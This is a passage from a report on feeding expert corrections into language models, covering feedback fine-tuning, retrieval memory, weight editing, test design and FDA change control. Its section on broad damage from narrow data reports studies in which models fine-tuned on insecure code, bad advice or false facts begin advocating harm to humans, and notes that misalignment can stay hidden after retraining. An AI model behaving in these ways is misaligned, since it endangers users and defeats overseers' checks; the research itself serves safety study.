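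A stricter filter that also undid personal edits gave Qwen and Llama their best accuracy but reduced their gains in agreement, so some of the edits labelled personal were probably useful to clinicians in general. Those labels were doubtful, because the tagger matched experts on only 52% of edits when deciding whether an edit was global or personal, compared with 75% when deciding whether it was clinical and about 78% of Gemma's edits when deciding whether it was grounded. The experts themselves agreed unanimously on only 64% of the edits they tested as global or personal. Clinicians evidently find it hard to tell a colleague's habit from a general standard, so a better tagger would not entirely solve the problem.

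Eight nurse practitioners also compared the models' summaries for ten admissions, judging only how well the notes supported each summary. They preferred the original model to the one trained on raw edits in eight of the ten. They rated the model trained on grounded edits better than the original in three admissions, equal in six and worse in one. They rated the model trained with the stricter filter better in five, equal in one and worse in four. Ten admissions are too few to choose between the filters, but the judgements support the main finding about raw edits. The 90 comparisons took 30 hours, or 20 minutes each, which suggests how much expert time a proper check requires.

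The main limitation is that GPT-5.5, rather than a clinician, made the training edits. It had access to what the final summary should contain and added whatever was missing. Its edits lengthened Qwen's drafts from an average of 107 words to 305. A doctor at the end of a shift is unlikely to triple the length of a draft and might well leave errors in it. Clinicians' edits could therefore teach the model less and also do less damage. The MIMIC-III records are also incomplete, so some information that looks unsupported may have been in a missing note.

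GPT-5.5 both made and labelled the edits, although the main results largely held when Claude Opus 4.8 did the labelling. The researchers studied one kind of document and models with at most eight billion parameters. None of the original models was as accurate as a hospital would want, and a stronger model might lose less accuracy. But a stronger model would also lack any test result missing from its input, so the reason for filtering remains.

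### Turning a sentence of feedback into examples

Filtering removes unsuitable edits but doesn't teach the model when to apply the others. In 2024, Stephan and colleagues designed a method called C3PO to teach this. It starts with a sentence such as "Don't use emojis when drafting emails to my boss" and uses a language model to write the training examples.

GPT-4 first lists types of request to which the feedback might apply. For each type, it writes some requests that are in scope and some that are near-scope. Requests that are clearly out of scope come from a public collection. The model that needs correcting answers all of them, then revises its in-scope answers to follow the feedback. Training reduces

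loss = DPO(in scope) + λ₁ × SFT(out of scope) + λ₂ × SFT(near scope)

The first term is the preference loss, with the revised answer as the better one. The other two are supervised (SFT) losses that use the model's own original answers as targets, so they penalise the model for moving away from what it would have said before. The developer sets the strength of these penalties with λ₁ and λ₂. Each piece of feedback came with 960 near-scope and 960 out-of-scope examples, and the researchers kept a fifth of the requests of each type for testing.

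Stephan and colleagues report that fine-tuning a model on feedback reduced overgeneralisation, the use of feedback where it doesn't apply, by 30% compared with putting the feedback in the prompt. Their average scores show a larger drop in unwanted change, about 70%, from 0.50 to 0.15. However, the fine-tuned model followed the feedback less closely where it did apply.

The examples outside the scope were essential. Preference training on the in-scope examples alone did worse than C3PO on both measures, scoring 0.33 for following the feedback and 0.52 for unwanted change. The researchers also tried a stricter penalty, which made the model match the original's probabilities for every possible next token outside the scope, but the model then followed the feedback much less well within the scope.

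C3PO relies on GPT-4 to guess the expert's intended scope from one sentence. If a teacher writes "Don't give away the answer" and GPT-4 treats a pupil's request to check finished homework as in scope, the method will train the wrong behaviour. The near-scope examples could help prevent this if the expert saw a few of them before training and said which should change. Experts find it easier to judge cases than to write rules, and judging twenty might take five minutes. Stephan and colleagues did not test this, and they and GPT-4 wrote the feedback used in the study.

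Some later work does without a written rule. Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, train on what users say next. In their example, a user asks for a yes-or-no answer to whether water is wet, gets "YES, water is wet", and complains that the answer should have been only yes or no. The program gives the model the complaint and recalculates the probability of each token in its earlier answer:

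signal for a token = log(probability after reading the complaint ÷ probability before)

If the probability of the unnecessary token "water" drops from 0.6 to 0.06, its signal is −2.3, and training makes it less likely. If the probability of "YES" doesn't change, its signal is zero.

Kleine Buening and colleagues trained four small models on 14,000 real conversations between ordinary users and older versions of ChatGPT. Qwen3 8B's score on a test of following instructions rose from 83.9% to 85.0%. Its scores on the other general tests also rose, but the smaller Qwen3 4B lost 1.2 points in mathematics and coding. Ordinary complaints contain usable information, which is encouraging, but these tests measure general ability. They don't measure whether the model stopped making the mistakes people had complained about, or whether it now gives curt answers to people who wanted explanations.

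### Broad damage from narrow data

Besides overgeneralising feedback, fine-tuning can change behaviour that seems unrelated to the training examples. In 2025, Betley and colleagues found that a model trained on insecure computer code began to advocate harming humans when answering unrelated questions. Researchers call this emergent misalignment, and later experiments also produced it by training models on bad medical advice.

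Whether fine-tuning on bad examples causes broad misalignment seems to depend partly on the examples' implied purpose. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) describes a control experiment in which Betley and colleagues presented the same insecure code as material for a security course, and most of the broad misalignment disappeared. The paper's explanation is that a small set of directions in the model's internal signals already represents a kind of character before fine-tuning, and that bad examples strengthen it. Blocking these directions throughout fine-tuning reduced misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero. Adding them to a copy of the model that had not been fine-tuned produced misaligned answers at rates of up to 45.4%.

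Ordinary corrections shouldn't cause such misalignment if they are right. *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (2026) notes that harmless versions of the same training sets do not cause comparable misalignment. But experts sometimes enter wrong corrections, and even wrong answers that aren't dangerous can cause misalignment. In *Knowingly Wrong*, Villegas-Suarez, Freire and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned the 27-billion-parameter model Qwen3.6 on false answers about mathematics, trivia, cooking and sports. In mathematics, mildly wrong answers led to about 4% misaligned replies on unrelated questions, and the most absurd ones led to over 60%. In all four subjects, misalignment was greater when the original model had found the false answers less believable.

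The researchers then trained the model to change its beliefs about single facts, using 12 recent events about which it had a firm and correct belief. One version of the training data came from a model instructed to assert a false outcome and never admit that it was false. The other described a world in which the false outcome had happened, along with its consequences. The second version caused less misalignment for 11 of the 12 facts. Measurements of the model's internal representations suggested a reason, since misalignment was highest when the model asserted the new claim while still representing the old one as true.

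Villegas-Suarez and colleagues argue that a model cannot distinguish a true update from a false one if the update contradicts what it learned before, as a new clinical guideline might. Their experiment tested only false claims, so the risk for true updates remains a hypothesis. If it is right, a hospital should take the small extra step of training the model on the trial that led to the guideline and what the guideline changes in practice, instead of only repeating the new rule.

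Screening the training data for harmful content would not have given a warning, because the false facts contained nothing harmful. A safety filter flagged at most 2.2% of the examples in any set of false facts, and GPT-4o flagged at most 1.2%. Both flagged at least 76% of the examples in sets of plainly harmful medical and financial advice.

### Correcting bad examples or deleting them

*Correct, Don't Delete* (Epifano, 2026) compared deleting bad examples from training data with keeping their questions and replacing the bad answers with good ones.

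Epifano fine-tuned Qwen2.5 14B on 6,849 examples of bad medical advice and an equal number of ordinary conversations. The fine-tuned model then answered 56 general questions, and another language model judged 28.5% of its coherent replies to be misaligned. Epifano repeated the training after deleting a random part of the bad advice or replacing it with corrections written by an AI model.

| Share of bad examples treated | Misaligned after deletion | Misaligned after correction |
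|---|---|---|
| 10% | 28.4% | 24.8% |
| 25% | 26.8% | 19.5% |
| 50% | 26.3% | 14.1% |

The difference at 10% could be due to chance, but those at 25% and 50% are clear. Deletion probably did so little because all the remaining medical examples were bad. Correcting a quarter of them gave the model some good medical answers to learn from and improved its replies to new medical questions by about 13 points out of 100 compared with deletion.

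The benefit seems to come from the correct content. Rewording the bad answers without correcting them brought no clear benefit. When Epifano deleted a quarter of the bad examples and added correct answers to other medical questions, misalignment fell to 23.1%, but correcting the examples themselves lowered it further, to 19.5%. Correction also worked better than deletion for Google's Gemma 4 12B and for a Qwen model trained on risky financial advice.

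Correct examples can also repair a model that is already misaligned. Epifano briefly trained the misaligned models on 1,712 corrected examples, which reduced misaligned replies from 28.5% to 2.4%. The same number of correct answers to other medical questions reduced them to 2.5%, and ordinary conversations reduced them to 14.9%. An organisation may therefore not need to find every bad correction if it has enough good ones from the same field.

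This result is encouraging, but the repair may be less complete than it looks. Epifano cites work by Dubiński and colleagues showing that further training can hide misalignment on general questions while leaving it in place for requests that resemble the original bad data. A medical assistant gets such requests every day, but Epifano did not test for this hidden misalignment. Each result also comes from only three training runs with a very small adapter in one layer of the model. The set-up was also extreme, since no hospital would knowingly start with thousands of bad answers.

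Multiple-choice medical tests did not detect the problem at all. Every version of the model scored within one percentage point of the original, although the judged quality of written answers varied by more than 50 points. Anand found something similar after weight editing, when a model lost much of its ability to use documents but its score on a general knowledge test barely changed. A developer who relies on such tests after fine-tuning could release a badly damaged assistant.

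### Learning a correction without using it

Training can also fail to fix the error it targets, even when someone has checked every correction. *Privileged Information Does Not Guarantee Privileged Guidance* (Qiu and Agarwal, 2026) reports this result from a small pilot on mathematics problems, using Qwen3 models with four and eight billion parameters.

The researchers collected wrong solutions to 125 questions from the smaller model and 102 from the larger one. GPT-5.6 Sol marked an error in each solution and wrote an instruction for repairing it. A copy of the model, which also had the worked solution, continued from the error and corrected it. The researchers kept only corrections that a checking program confirmed and that made sense without the worked solution. They then replaced 25%, 50% or 100% of another training method's steps with supervised fine-tuning on these corrections.

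With more correction training, the models assigned higher probability to corrections for questions held out from training. But when they had to continue from an error on their own, all the versions trained on corrections did worse than the version trained without them. When they started from the original question, a few versions did slightly better, with no consistent pattern. Training only on corrections also lowered average accuracy on five mathematics competitions, by 7.25 percentage points for the smaller model and 2.42 for the larger one.

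The pilot can't rule out a useful effect. The held-out tests had only 25 and 20 questions, so each question was worth four or five percentage points, and the original models already answered 86% to 92% of them correctly. Models wrote all the corrections, and a human teacher might explain the error better.

Another experiment in the paper suggests why a correct continuation may teach so little about the error before it. Models given the worked solution recovered from a wrong start in 74.5% to 88.5% of attempts, compared with 48.5% to 66% without it. But when asked whether a partial solution was correct so far, models with the worked solution identified only 13% to 25.5% of the wrong ones. They could reach the right answer without identifying the mistake, perhaps by using the worked solution to solve the problem again. A teacher's corrected answer may be weak training material for the same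 reason if it gives the right steps without saying what was wrong with the old ones.

A falling loss during fine-tuning is poor evidence that a correction has worked, even when measured on held-out corrections. To check, the developer has to have the fine-tuned model answer new questions without help and count how often it repeats the old error.

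## The three channels compared on the same corrections

Studies of a single channel use different facts, models and tests, so their scores can't show which channel works best. A few experiments have given a model the same new information through two or more channels. That information came from databases, researchers or other models, never from an expert at work, so these experiments compare the channels but don't test the corrections people would put into them.

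### Facts that follow from a corrected fact

When Lionel Messi joins a new football club, the league he plays in changes too, and perhaps the country he lives in, but not who his mother is. Cohen, Biran and colleagues (2023) called these further changes "ripple effects" in *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models*. They changed facts in several models with ROME, MEMIT and an older editing method. For comparison, they left some models unedited and put the new fact in the prompt after the words "Imagine that".

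The prompt worked much better than ROME. When tested on facts about well-known subjects, the seven-billion-parameter LLaMA model got 57.2% of the logical consequences right with the prompt and 22.0% with ROME. On facts about the same subject that should not have changed, it scored 78.0% with the prompt and 20.6% with ROME. The ROME edit usually failed to spread to the facts that depended on it, and it also damaged facts that didn't.

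The comparison included only changes that had worked on the original question. The prompt also always contained the right fact, whereas a retrieval memory has to find it first. Even with the fact in the prompt, LLaMA missed many of its consequences, but 71% of the model's failures were replies such as "unknown", compared with 45% after ROME. A clinician would normally prefer such a reply to a wrong answer.

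These models are old, but Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues found a similar gap between prompting and fine-tuning with Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash (*On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, 2025). In one test, the training sentences named a fictional celebrity and then described her, for example as the director of a certain film. The model then had to pick the name that matched a description. After fine-tuning, it was almost always wrong because it chose names that had come after a description in training. When all the training sentences were in its prompt instead, it was almost always right.

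The gap between fine-tuning and prompting was smaller when the facts formed a connected body of knowledge, such as a family tree of invented animals and their properties. Fine-tuning then did better than chance on reversed facts, though still worse than prompting. Neither method did well when the model knew only which group an animal belonged to and had to infer everything else. For the largest collections, the researchers had to leave seven-eighths of the documents out of the prompt because the model performed worse with longer prompts. An organisation that puts every correction into every request may have the same problem.

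### Twenty facts, one after another

In *Can a Language Model Continually Learn Facts in its Weights?*, O'Neill, Kirkby and colleagues (2026) tested what happens to earlier corrections as new ones arrive. They fine-tuned Qwen3 4B on 20 invented facts in sequence. One fact was that a metal called Zorvathine melts when cooled below −10 °C. One version of the training data repeated each fact in two fixed formats, and the other presented each fact in 24 ways, including rewordings, questions and consequences.

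After the twentieth fact, the model trained on repetition correctly answered 1% of questions about the first 19 facts, and the model trained on varied examples correctly answered 46%. The model trained on varied examples also scored about 46% on questions that required using a fact. The original model scored 83% on similar questions about other invented facts when the relevant fact was in its prompt.

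How long the model retained a fact depended mainly on how the researchers trained it on later facts. Using varied examples for the later facts raised accuracy on an earlier fact by about 38 percentage points, while using them for the earlier fact made no clear difference. A model can therefore lose a carefully prepared correction because someone prepared the next ten badly. When the model trained on repetition had lost a fact completely, more than two-thirds of its wrong answers contained something from a later fact.

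Even the better training made the model worse at other tasks. After it was trained on 20 facts, its score on a mixed test of mathematics, general knowledge and following formats fell from 81.0% to 62.3%. Its score for using new facts in its prompt also fell, from 83.3% to 73.9%. The invented facts mostly contradicted what the model had already learned, which probably made them harder to learn than most real corrections.

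### When retrieval has to find the correction

*Understanding the Limits of Lifelong Knowledge Editing in LLMs* (Thede, Roth and colleagues, 2025) tested several channels in five open models, including a memory with a search step to find the relevant entries. The test used more than 500,000 questions based on changes in Wikidata, a public database of facts. ROME and MEMIT ruined a model within a few hundred updates. Fine-tuning with small adapters worked for about the first 100,000 updates, after which performance declined, although blending each new adapter with the earlier ones largely prevented this.

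Retrieval did best by far. It answered nearly all the original questions, 78.6% of reworded ones, and 66.2% of those phrased in the style of a character such as a pirate or detective. It took at most twice as long to answer. But accuracy on older reworded questions fell as the store grew, and questions that combined two new facts hardly improved, because the search found both facts for only 10% of them.

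The test favoured retrieval because the store contained the original questions with their answers. Retrieval did much worse in a medical comparison, *MedKIT* (Thede, Atri and colleagues, 2026), which used 283 recent findings from a cancer database. Each finding was that one treatment was better than, worse than or no different from another for a particular condition. *MedKIT* fed these findings in weekly batches to five models with four or eight billion parameters, using 12 methods. A doctor helped to write the test questions, and two other doctors scored 100 answers to check the automatic grading, but the corrections came from the database.

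Fine-tuning raised accuracy by an average of 49 percentage points on the original question, 36 on a reworded version and 19 when the question named the two treatments in reverse order. It did not meaningfully improve accuracy when the model had to explain a comparison or recommend a treatment. MEMIT raised accuracy on the original question by 21 points and AlphaEdit lowered it by nine, and both severely damaged performance on harder questions. A keyword search added only 11 points on the original question and almost nothing on the others.

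Retrieval most likely did poorly because the keyword search put the right evidence among its top three results only about 40% of the time. When the researchers supplied the right evidence, accuracy rose by 20 to 50 points on every type of question, including those where all 12 methods had failed. Descriptions of cancer trials are very similar, which probably makes the right one hard to find. A hospital should test the search on its own corrections before concluding anything about retrieval in general.

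Fine-tuning's advantage also faded. After training on later batches, the models had typically lost 20 to 30 points of their gain on earlier findings. They also lost a little accuracy on neighbouring cancer facts and some general abilities, while retrieval barely affected either. The two models adapted to medicine showed the same pattern as the general ones.

### Side effects without any change to the weights

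Correcting a model without changing its weights can still cause side effects. *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (2026) compares eight methods on facts that changed between monthly copies of Wikipedia, using Qwen3 8B. One method, GEPA, repeatedly rewrites the model's instructions and keeps the versions that score best. It learned the changed facts better than any other method, but its F1 score on unchanged facts fell from 0.32 to 0.26. GEPA's scoring included only changed facts, so it did not penalize this loss. The score on unchanged facts fell further, from about 0.30 to 0.15, with a form of fine-tuning meant to keep the model close to its earlier version.

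Corrections to behaviour show the same trade-off. Stephan and colleagues found that their model overapplied feedback placed in its prompt, so they asked it to reason first about whether the feedback applied. This halved the unwanted change, but the score for following the feedback fell from 0.68 to 0.40. The model had become more cautious but not much better at recognising when the feedback applied. The model was a small one from 2023, and a current one would probably judge this better.

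*Knowledge Updating?* (He, Song and Sun, 2025) puts a similar check after the search. The model judges whether the text it found is relevant to the question and, if not, answers without it. The paper compares this approach with ten editing methods on three models. No editing method did well on all four kinds of question tested: the corrected question, rewordings of it, questions about the correction's consequences, and unrelated questions. Retrieval with the check gave balanced results across the four.

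### One dosing correction in each channel

None of these experiments tested a dosing rule that applies only to some patients, so the following is inferred from their results. Suppose an assistant recommends halving the dose of a drug when a patient's eGFR, an estimate of how well the kidneys filter blood, is below 30. A new guideline raises the threshold to 45, but only for patients with chronic kidney disease. (The drug and the numbers are invented.) The assistant drafts a full dose for a patient with the disease and an eGFR of 38, and a clinician changes it to half.

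The advice should change only for patients with chronic kidney disease whose eGFR is from 30 up to 45. The near-scope patients include someone whose eGFR has dropped to 38 for two days because of dehydration, someone with the disease and an eGFR of 50, and someone with the disease who takes a different drug.

With a retrieval memory, the clinician writes a sentence that gives the drug, the new threshold and the condition, and the program stores it with the original case. The dehydrated patient is most at risk of having the correction wrongly applied, because the search will find the two cases almost identical and the model has to detect that the condition isn't met. The search may also miss a patient the correction should cover if the notes describe the kidney disease in unusual terms. To undo the correction, someone deletes the entry and anything the program has derived from it.

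For weight editing, a developer turns the correction into a subject, a relation and an object, perhaps "the eGFR threshold for halving this drug" and "45". This form has no obvious place for the kidney disease. If the developer leaves it out, everyone who takes the drug and has an eGFR from 30 up to 45 may get half a dose. The edited model may also state the new threshold correctly but still recommend the full dose for a patient at 38, because that answer is a ripple effect. The developer can undo the edit by restoring a saved copy of the weights, but then has to redo every later edit.

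For fine-tuning, the clinician only has to supply the corrected draft, but the draft shows a lower dose without the reason for it. The model might learn to halve the dose of this drug for anyone with an eGFR of 38, or to lower doses whenever a note mentions kidneys. The developer therefore needs many more examples, including the dehydrated patient and the patient with an eGFR of 50, both on full doses, and a clinician has to check them. To undo only this correction, the developer has to retrain the adapter without it and then repeat the safety evaluation that Tablan and colleagues mention.

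Retrieval memory looks like the best of the three channels, mainly because it keeps the condition in words a pharmacist can read. An ordinary dosing program would be safer still, because it would apply the threshold exactly to whatever diagnosis and eGFR it received.

The table compares the channels more generally. An asterisk marks anything that isn't based on a study in which domain experts gave the corrections. The gains in percentage points come from the cancer study by Thede and colleagues and are changes in accuracy, not fix rates. For example, if a model had started with a third of the answers right, a gain of 49 points would reduce its errors by a net 73% or so.

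| | Retrieval memory | Weight editing | Fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input needed | A short correction, stored with its question | A subject, a relation and a new object* | Many corrected examples, and others outside the scope* |
| Fix rate | From +11 points to nearly every original question, depending on the search* | From −9 to +21 points after repeated edits* | About +49 points at first, less after later training* |
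| Spread to similar cases | Good if the search finds the entry* | Poor* | +36 points when reworded, +19 when reversed* |
| Typical side effect | Contradictory answers; entries used in the wrong case* | Damage to neighbouring facts and general ability* | Lost earlier corrections; use outside the scope* |
| Reversibility | Delete the entry and anything derived from it* | Restore saved weights and redo later edits* | Remove the adapter, or retrain without the example* |
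| Can an expert inspect it? | Yes, as text | No* | Only the training examples* |
| Who must operate it? | Expert staff, once a developer has set it up | A developer* | A developer* |

The claims without an asterisk all rest on the cataract chatbot at a single hospital in Bangalore.

### Remembering first and training later

An organisation could combine channels by putting a correction in memory at once and training the model on it later, when there are enough corrections to justify the work. *Dual-Layer Agentic Memory with Fast Write Routing and Slow Consolidation* (2026) describes a system that does this. It turns each stored fact into question-and-answer pairs and fine-tunes the model on them. It then tests the model on the fact without access to the memory, and deletes the memory entry only if enough of the answers are right.

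This safeguard is sensible, but it checks each fact too early to catch the forgetting that O'Neill and colleagues found. A fact can pass the check in March and be lost by June because of how the developer trained the model on the facts in between, and by then its entry has been deleted. The organisation should keep an archive of deleted entries and repeat the questions after every round of training. The questions should also include near-scope cases, because a model that halves the dose for every patient at 38 would pass a test that covered only patients with kidney disease.

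The quality of the training examples matters too. The system in *Beyond Inference-Only Deployment* (2026) uses a language model to turn each remembered fact into 20 short conversations with different styles of question, then trains an adapter on them. Lampinen and colleagues had a model infer what followed from the training documents and added these inferences to the training data. Fine-tuning on the enlarged set did about as well as the prompt on the celebrity test and better on several others. For the dosing correction, this step might produce the advice for a patient at 38 from the new threshold. It might also produce a wrong inference about the dehydrated patient, so a clinician would need to check the additions.

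Training on remembered material can still lose much of the material's value. *Externalise the Memory* (2026) reports an experiment in which agents had to reach a target in an environment. In a preregistered comparison, an agent that retrieved its past experience succeeded 23 percentage points more often than one trained on it. In another comparison, with identical weights, adding retrieval raised success by 34 percentage points. Finding a target is very different from giving medical advice, but the result is a reason to keep the memory switched on after training.

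Another kind of hybrid sorts feedback by scope before learning from it. *Different Feedback, Different Updates* (2026) describes SLIFT, a system that breaks each piece of feedback into parts. SLIFT uses requirements that any good answer should meet to change the model's default behaviour, and sends refinements that suit only some requests to a separate component, which applies them where relevant. It ignores parts from which it can't learn anything reliable. The system performed well on two collections of user feedback, including *MemoryBench* (2025), which uses a program to simulate users' reactions. The dosing correction would be hard to sort this way, because the clinician's edit changes one number, and the condition that limits when the edit applies may appear only in the patient's record.

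## Testing a correction before and after it goes live

The clinician who changed the dosing rule can find out whether the change worked without reading any code. She needs a list of questions and the assistant's answers to them from before and after the correction. A developer has to keep the old version available and run the questions through both versions, but she can do the rest in a spreadsheet.

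### Four kinds of test case

| Test case | Example | Right result |
|---|---|---|
| Original | The patient with chronic kidney disease and an eGFR of 38 | Half dose |
| Similar | The same disease with an eGFR of 31 or 44, or described in unusual terms | Half dose |
| Near-scope | The dehydrated patient at 38, a patient with the disease at 50, a different drug | Same advice as before |
| Unrelated | A random sample of last month's questions | No worse than before |

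The similar cases show how often the correction works, and the near-scope and unrelated cases show its side effects. The clinician should write down the right answers before she sees the assistant's new ones, because physicians who saw an AI's answer first were more likely to defer to it.

The developer should also run the old version twice, to see how many answers get worse by chance.

Tests also become less informative when they are reused. If the clinician rewords the correction every time a test fails, she may end up fitting it to those particular questions, as the film-review practitioners did with their 100 development reviews. She should keep some questions back for a final check.

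### How much 30 clean answers prove

Suppose a correction breaks a share p of the answers outside its scope, and the clinician checks n of them, chosen independently and at random. The chance that she finds nothing wrong is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest damage rate that is still plausible at 95% confidence, we set this chance to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3 ÷ n

The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3, and the logarithm of 1 − p is close to −p when p is small. With 30 clean tests, the clinician can rule out only damage rates above about 10%. She needs 300 clean tests to rule out rates above 1%. If one of the 300 answers is broken, the limit rises to about 1.6%.

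The mathematics teacher's correction would do more harm than good if its side-effect rate were above 1.9%, so she would need about 160 tests, all without side effects, to be confident that it was worth keeping. If the true rate were 2%, a set of 30 tests would show no side effects 55% of the time.

This calculation assumes that the person checking notices every broken answer. If she notices only a share s of them, the limit becomes

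p ≈ 3 ÷ (n × s)

The physicians who reviewed drafted replies to patients caught about one-third of the faulty ones. If they had checked 30 answers after a correction and found nothing wrong, the correction could still have damaged close to 30% of all answers. A developer can estimate the share of errors a reviewer catches by hiding a few known errors among the tests. Showing the old and new answers side by side, with the differences marked, should raise that share.

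### Damage in a small group of cases

A random sample can easily miss a small group of cases in which nearly every answer is wrong. When the cancer-trial system misapplied a rule, it gave wrong answers to almost all of a group of 17 questions, out of 1,201 in total. A random sample of 31 questions would have had about a one-in-three chance of including one of these wrong answers. Testing one question from each of the 31 question types would have taken the same amount of work and revealed the problem about 94% of the time.

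One question per group is enough only if the correction breaks nearly every answer in the group. If it breaks a fifth of them, testers need 14 questions from that group for a 95% chance of finding a broken answer. That adds up to 434 questions across 31 groups, so it makes sense to test most heavily where a mistake would hurt someone. Clinicians are probably better than developers at choosing the groups, because they know which patients and drugs look alike on paper but need to be handled differently.

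### Choosing tests that are likely to fail

People who are not paid to test software will check very few cases. In *You Are the Only Possible Oracle*, Groce, Kulesza and colleagues (2014) looked for ways to make those few checks more useful. In software testing, an "oracle" is whoever can tell whether an output is right, so you are the oracle for a program that sorts your email.

The researchers tried three ways of picking 5 to 25 messages for a person to check after a classifier had sorted them by topic. The first picked the messages the classifier was least confident about, the second picked those least like its training messages, and the third picked those with the fewest informative words. All three found mistakes more often than random selection did. One news classifier misclassified only 3.5% of messages overall, but it had misclassified 63% of the messages picked for low confidence.

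Groce and colleagues also simulated what people might do by instinct, such as checking a typical example of each topic. This usually worked no better than random selection and sometimes worked worse, because even poor classifiers get typical cases right. A teacher who tests a chatbot on textbook exercises may miss its errors for the same reason.

Selecting messages on which a classifier had low confidence did not help find "surprise failures", the mistakes it makes with high confidence. Selecting unusual messages found significantly more of these failures than random selection did in three of the six combinations of classifier and data.

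Forty-eight people from a university then tested the program. None had studied computer science beyond an introductory course. Each spent ten minutes with each of four versions, looking for about 30 mistakes in 200 messages.

| How the program suggested messages | Mistakes found |
|---|---|
| Low confidence | 12.2 |
| Unlike the training messages | 10.3 |
| Few informative words | 10.0 |
| No suggestions | 6.5 |

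The best version nearly doubled the number of mistakes people found, though they still missed more than half. The methods also helped people find different mistakes. For example, one short message asked about a religious group called Mission Aviation Fellowship, and the classifier had labeled it as being about computers with high confidence. When the program suggested messages with few informative words, 19 of the 23 people who had this message in their set caught the mistake, compared with 9 of 24 when it suggested messages the classifier had labeled with low confidence.

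The program also copied each judgement to similar messages with the same predicted topic, so an average of 55 judgements covered 117 messages. The copied approvals were right 92% of the time, but the copied rejections were right only 19% of the time. It therefore seems fairly safe to copy approvals to similar messages, but not rejections.

Tests picked in this way can't be used to estimate a damage rate, since they make the program look far worse than it is. The clinician needs a random sample to estimate the rate and a targeted one to find faults. For an assistant, a developer could rank last month's questions by their similarity to the correction and show her the closest ones that the correction shouldn't affect. Groce and colleagues didn't test this method, but stored corrections have tended to cause damage on questions like these.

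### Tests that a model writes or judges

TellOnce uses language models to write test cases, and PromptDecipher supplies simulated pupils. These tools save typing, but a model with no information about dehydrated patients whose eGFR is temporarily low won't generate a test for one, so the expert should add the cases that worry her.

Letting a model judge the answers is riskier, since the teaching consultants disagreed with some of the scoring model's ratings. The team that Szymanski and colleagues observed had a model rate their simulated lecturer's questions against criteria that one team member had written. The ratings ranged from good to excellent, which gave the developers confidence in the simulator. The project manager guessed that the developers' own criteria for the chatbot itself were about a six out of ten, and that experts could raise them to a nine.

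A model can probably be trusted more with a narrower question, such as whether the new answer gives different advice from the old one. That requires only comparing the two texts, not judging which advice is right, and the expert then reads only the answers the model flags. If the model misses one change in five, s is 0.8, and 300 answers with no reported change put the upper limit on damage at 1.25% instead of 1%. The higher limit seems acceptable if it saves the expert from reading all 300 answers, though the expert still has to check the model on a sample.

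### Who should approve a change

The person who wrote a correction is a poor choice as its only approver, because if she has misunderstood the guideline, she will misjudge the tests in the same way. Asking a colleague to read the correction helps, but many errors can still get through. If each reader independently misses two-thirds of errors, both will miss 44% of them (⅔ × ⅔). Colleagues with the same training probably overlook many of the same errors, which would raise that share. A colleague is more likely to spot problems by looking at the answers that changed than by reading only the correction.

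A designated editor, like the senior surgeon in Bangalore, can also notice when a new entry contradicts an old one. But relying on one editor can delay corrections, and the editor may replace a colleague's reasonable preference with their own. Developers, by contrast, can confirm that the tests ran and restore the old version, but they usually can't tell whether patients should wait ten days or two weeks before washing their hair.

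It makes sense for the expert who writes a correction to state its scope and the expected answers, for a second expert to judge the answers that changed, and for the developer to release or withdraw the correction. A doctor's preference about bullet points doesn't need all these steps if it affects only that doctor's drafts, and the doctor can approve it alone.

### Change control for clinical devices

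Medical device manufacturers already work under rules of this kind. In the United States, a manufacturer generally needs to file a new submission with the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before making a change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness. A predetermined change control plan lets the FDA review certain future changes in advance, so the manufacturer can later make them without a new submission. The plan describes the intended changes, how the manufacturer will develop and test them, and their likely benefits and risks. The FDA's current recommendations are in its nonbinding guidance, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025).

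In the December 2024 version of its guidance, FDA recommends that the manufacturer set the pass mark in advance and compare each modified device with both the original and the most recent version. Without the comparison with the original, ten updates that each lowered accuracy by one percentage point could all pass, even though the device had lost ten points in total. The test data should be separate from the training data. If a change fails and the manufacturer can't resolve the failure, it should record the failure and not make the change. The agency also asks how the manufacturer will test the device for high-risk groups of patients, monitor it in use and return to an earlier version if necessary.

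Clinicians' corrections to chat assistants currently fall mostly outside this system because the assistants are not authorised devices. According to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026), the law excludes software for administrative support and patient records. It also excludes some software that advises clinicians, provided they can independently review the basis for its recommendations. By June 2026 the FDA did not appear to have authorised any device that uses generative AI, which produces text or images. MedTech Dive reported after August that there were still none on the market.

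The law firm Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) says it remains unclear how the FDA regards the full range of clinical documentation tools. National Law Review's *Ringing in the New Year with Digital Health* (2026) reports that the agency has decided to ease enforcement for certain software that recommends a single diagnosis or treatment to a clinician.

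If an assistant became an authorised device, clinicians' corrections would only partly fit a change control plan. The plan belongs to the manufacturer, and the agency recommends limiting it to a small number of specific changes that the manufacturer can test. A manufacturer could plan to retrain a model every quarter on corrections of a certain kind, with fixed tests, but it could hardly list in advance everything a doctor might type into a correction box. The agency will consider automatic changes and changes that differ between hospitals, but it suggests that manufacturers set clear boundaries for automatic updates.

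The closest example in the 2024 guidance is a hypothetical program that recommends ventilator settings. Its manufacturer plans to retrain it for patients with a particular condition and installs the new version only at the hospitals concerned. In one variation, the manufacturer has to judge the results against a different reference standard from the one in the plan, so it needs a new submission. Experts who revise their criteria as they go could cause the same problem.

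Few manufacturers use these plans. Eglovitch (2026), in *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices*, reports that Dabek and colleagues found them for 43 of the 794 AI devices (5.4%) authorised from 2023 to 2025. The researchers called this a possible missed opportunity and could not identify what kept manufacturers from using the plans.

The rules may change. In August, FDA (2026) asked for comments on how to evaluate generative AI devices and monitor them after release. Lenz (2026) points out in *Regulating a Moving Target* that the discussion paper, which contains 26 questions, is not even draft guidance. Scott Gottlieb, a former head of the agency, wants Congress to write separate rules for models that academic medical centres develop and use themselves, according to *Experts favor a new regulatory framework for clinical AI models*, an article from RAPS, a society for regulatory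 professionals. Such rules would matter to a teaching hospital that trained a model on its own doctors' edits.

### A lighter version for schools

PromptDecipher requires a test cycle, and Kadir's system includes a review step. Both are simple forms of change control, but a teacher who uses an ordinary chat assistant can skip such checks.

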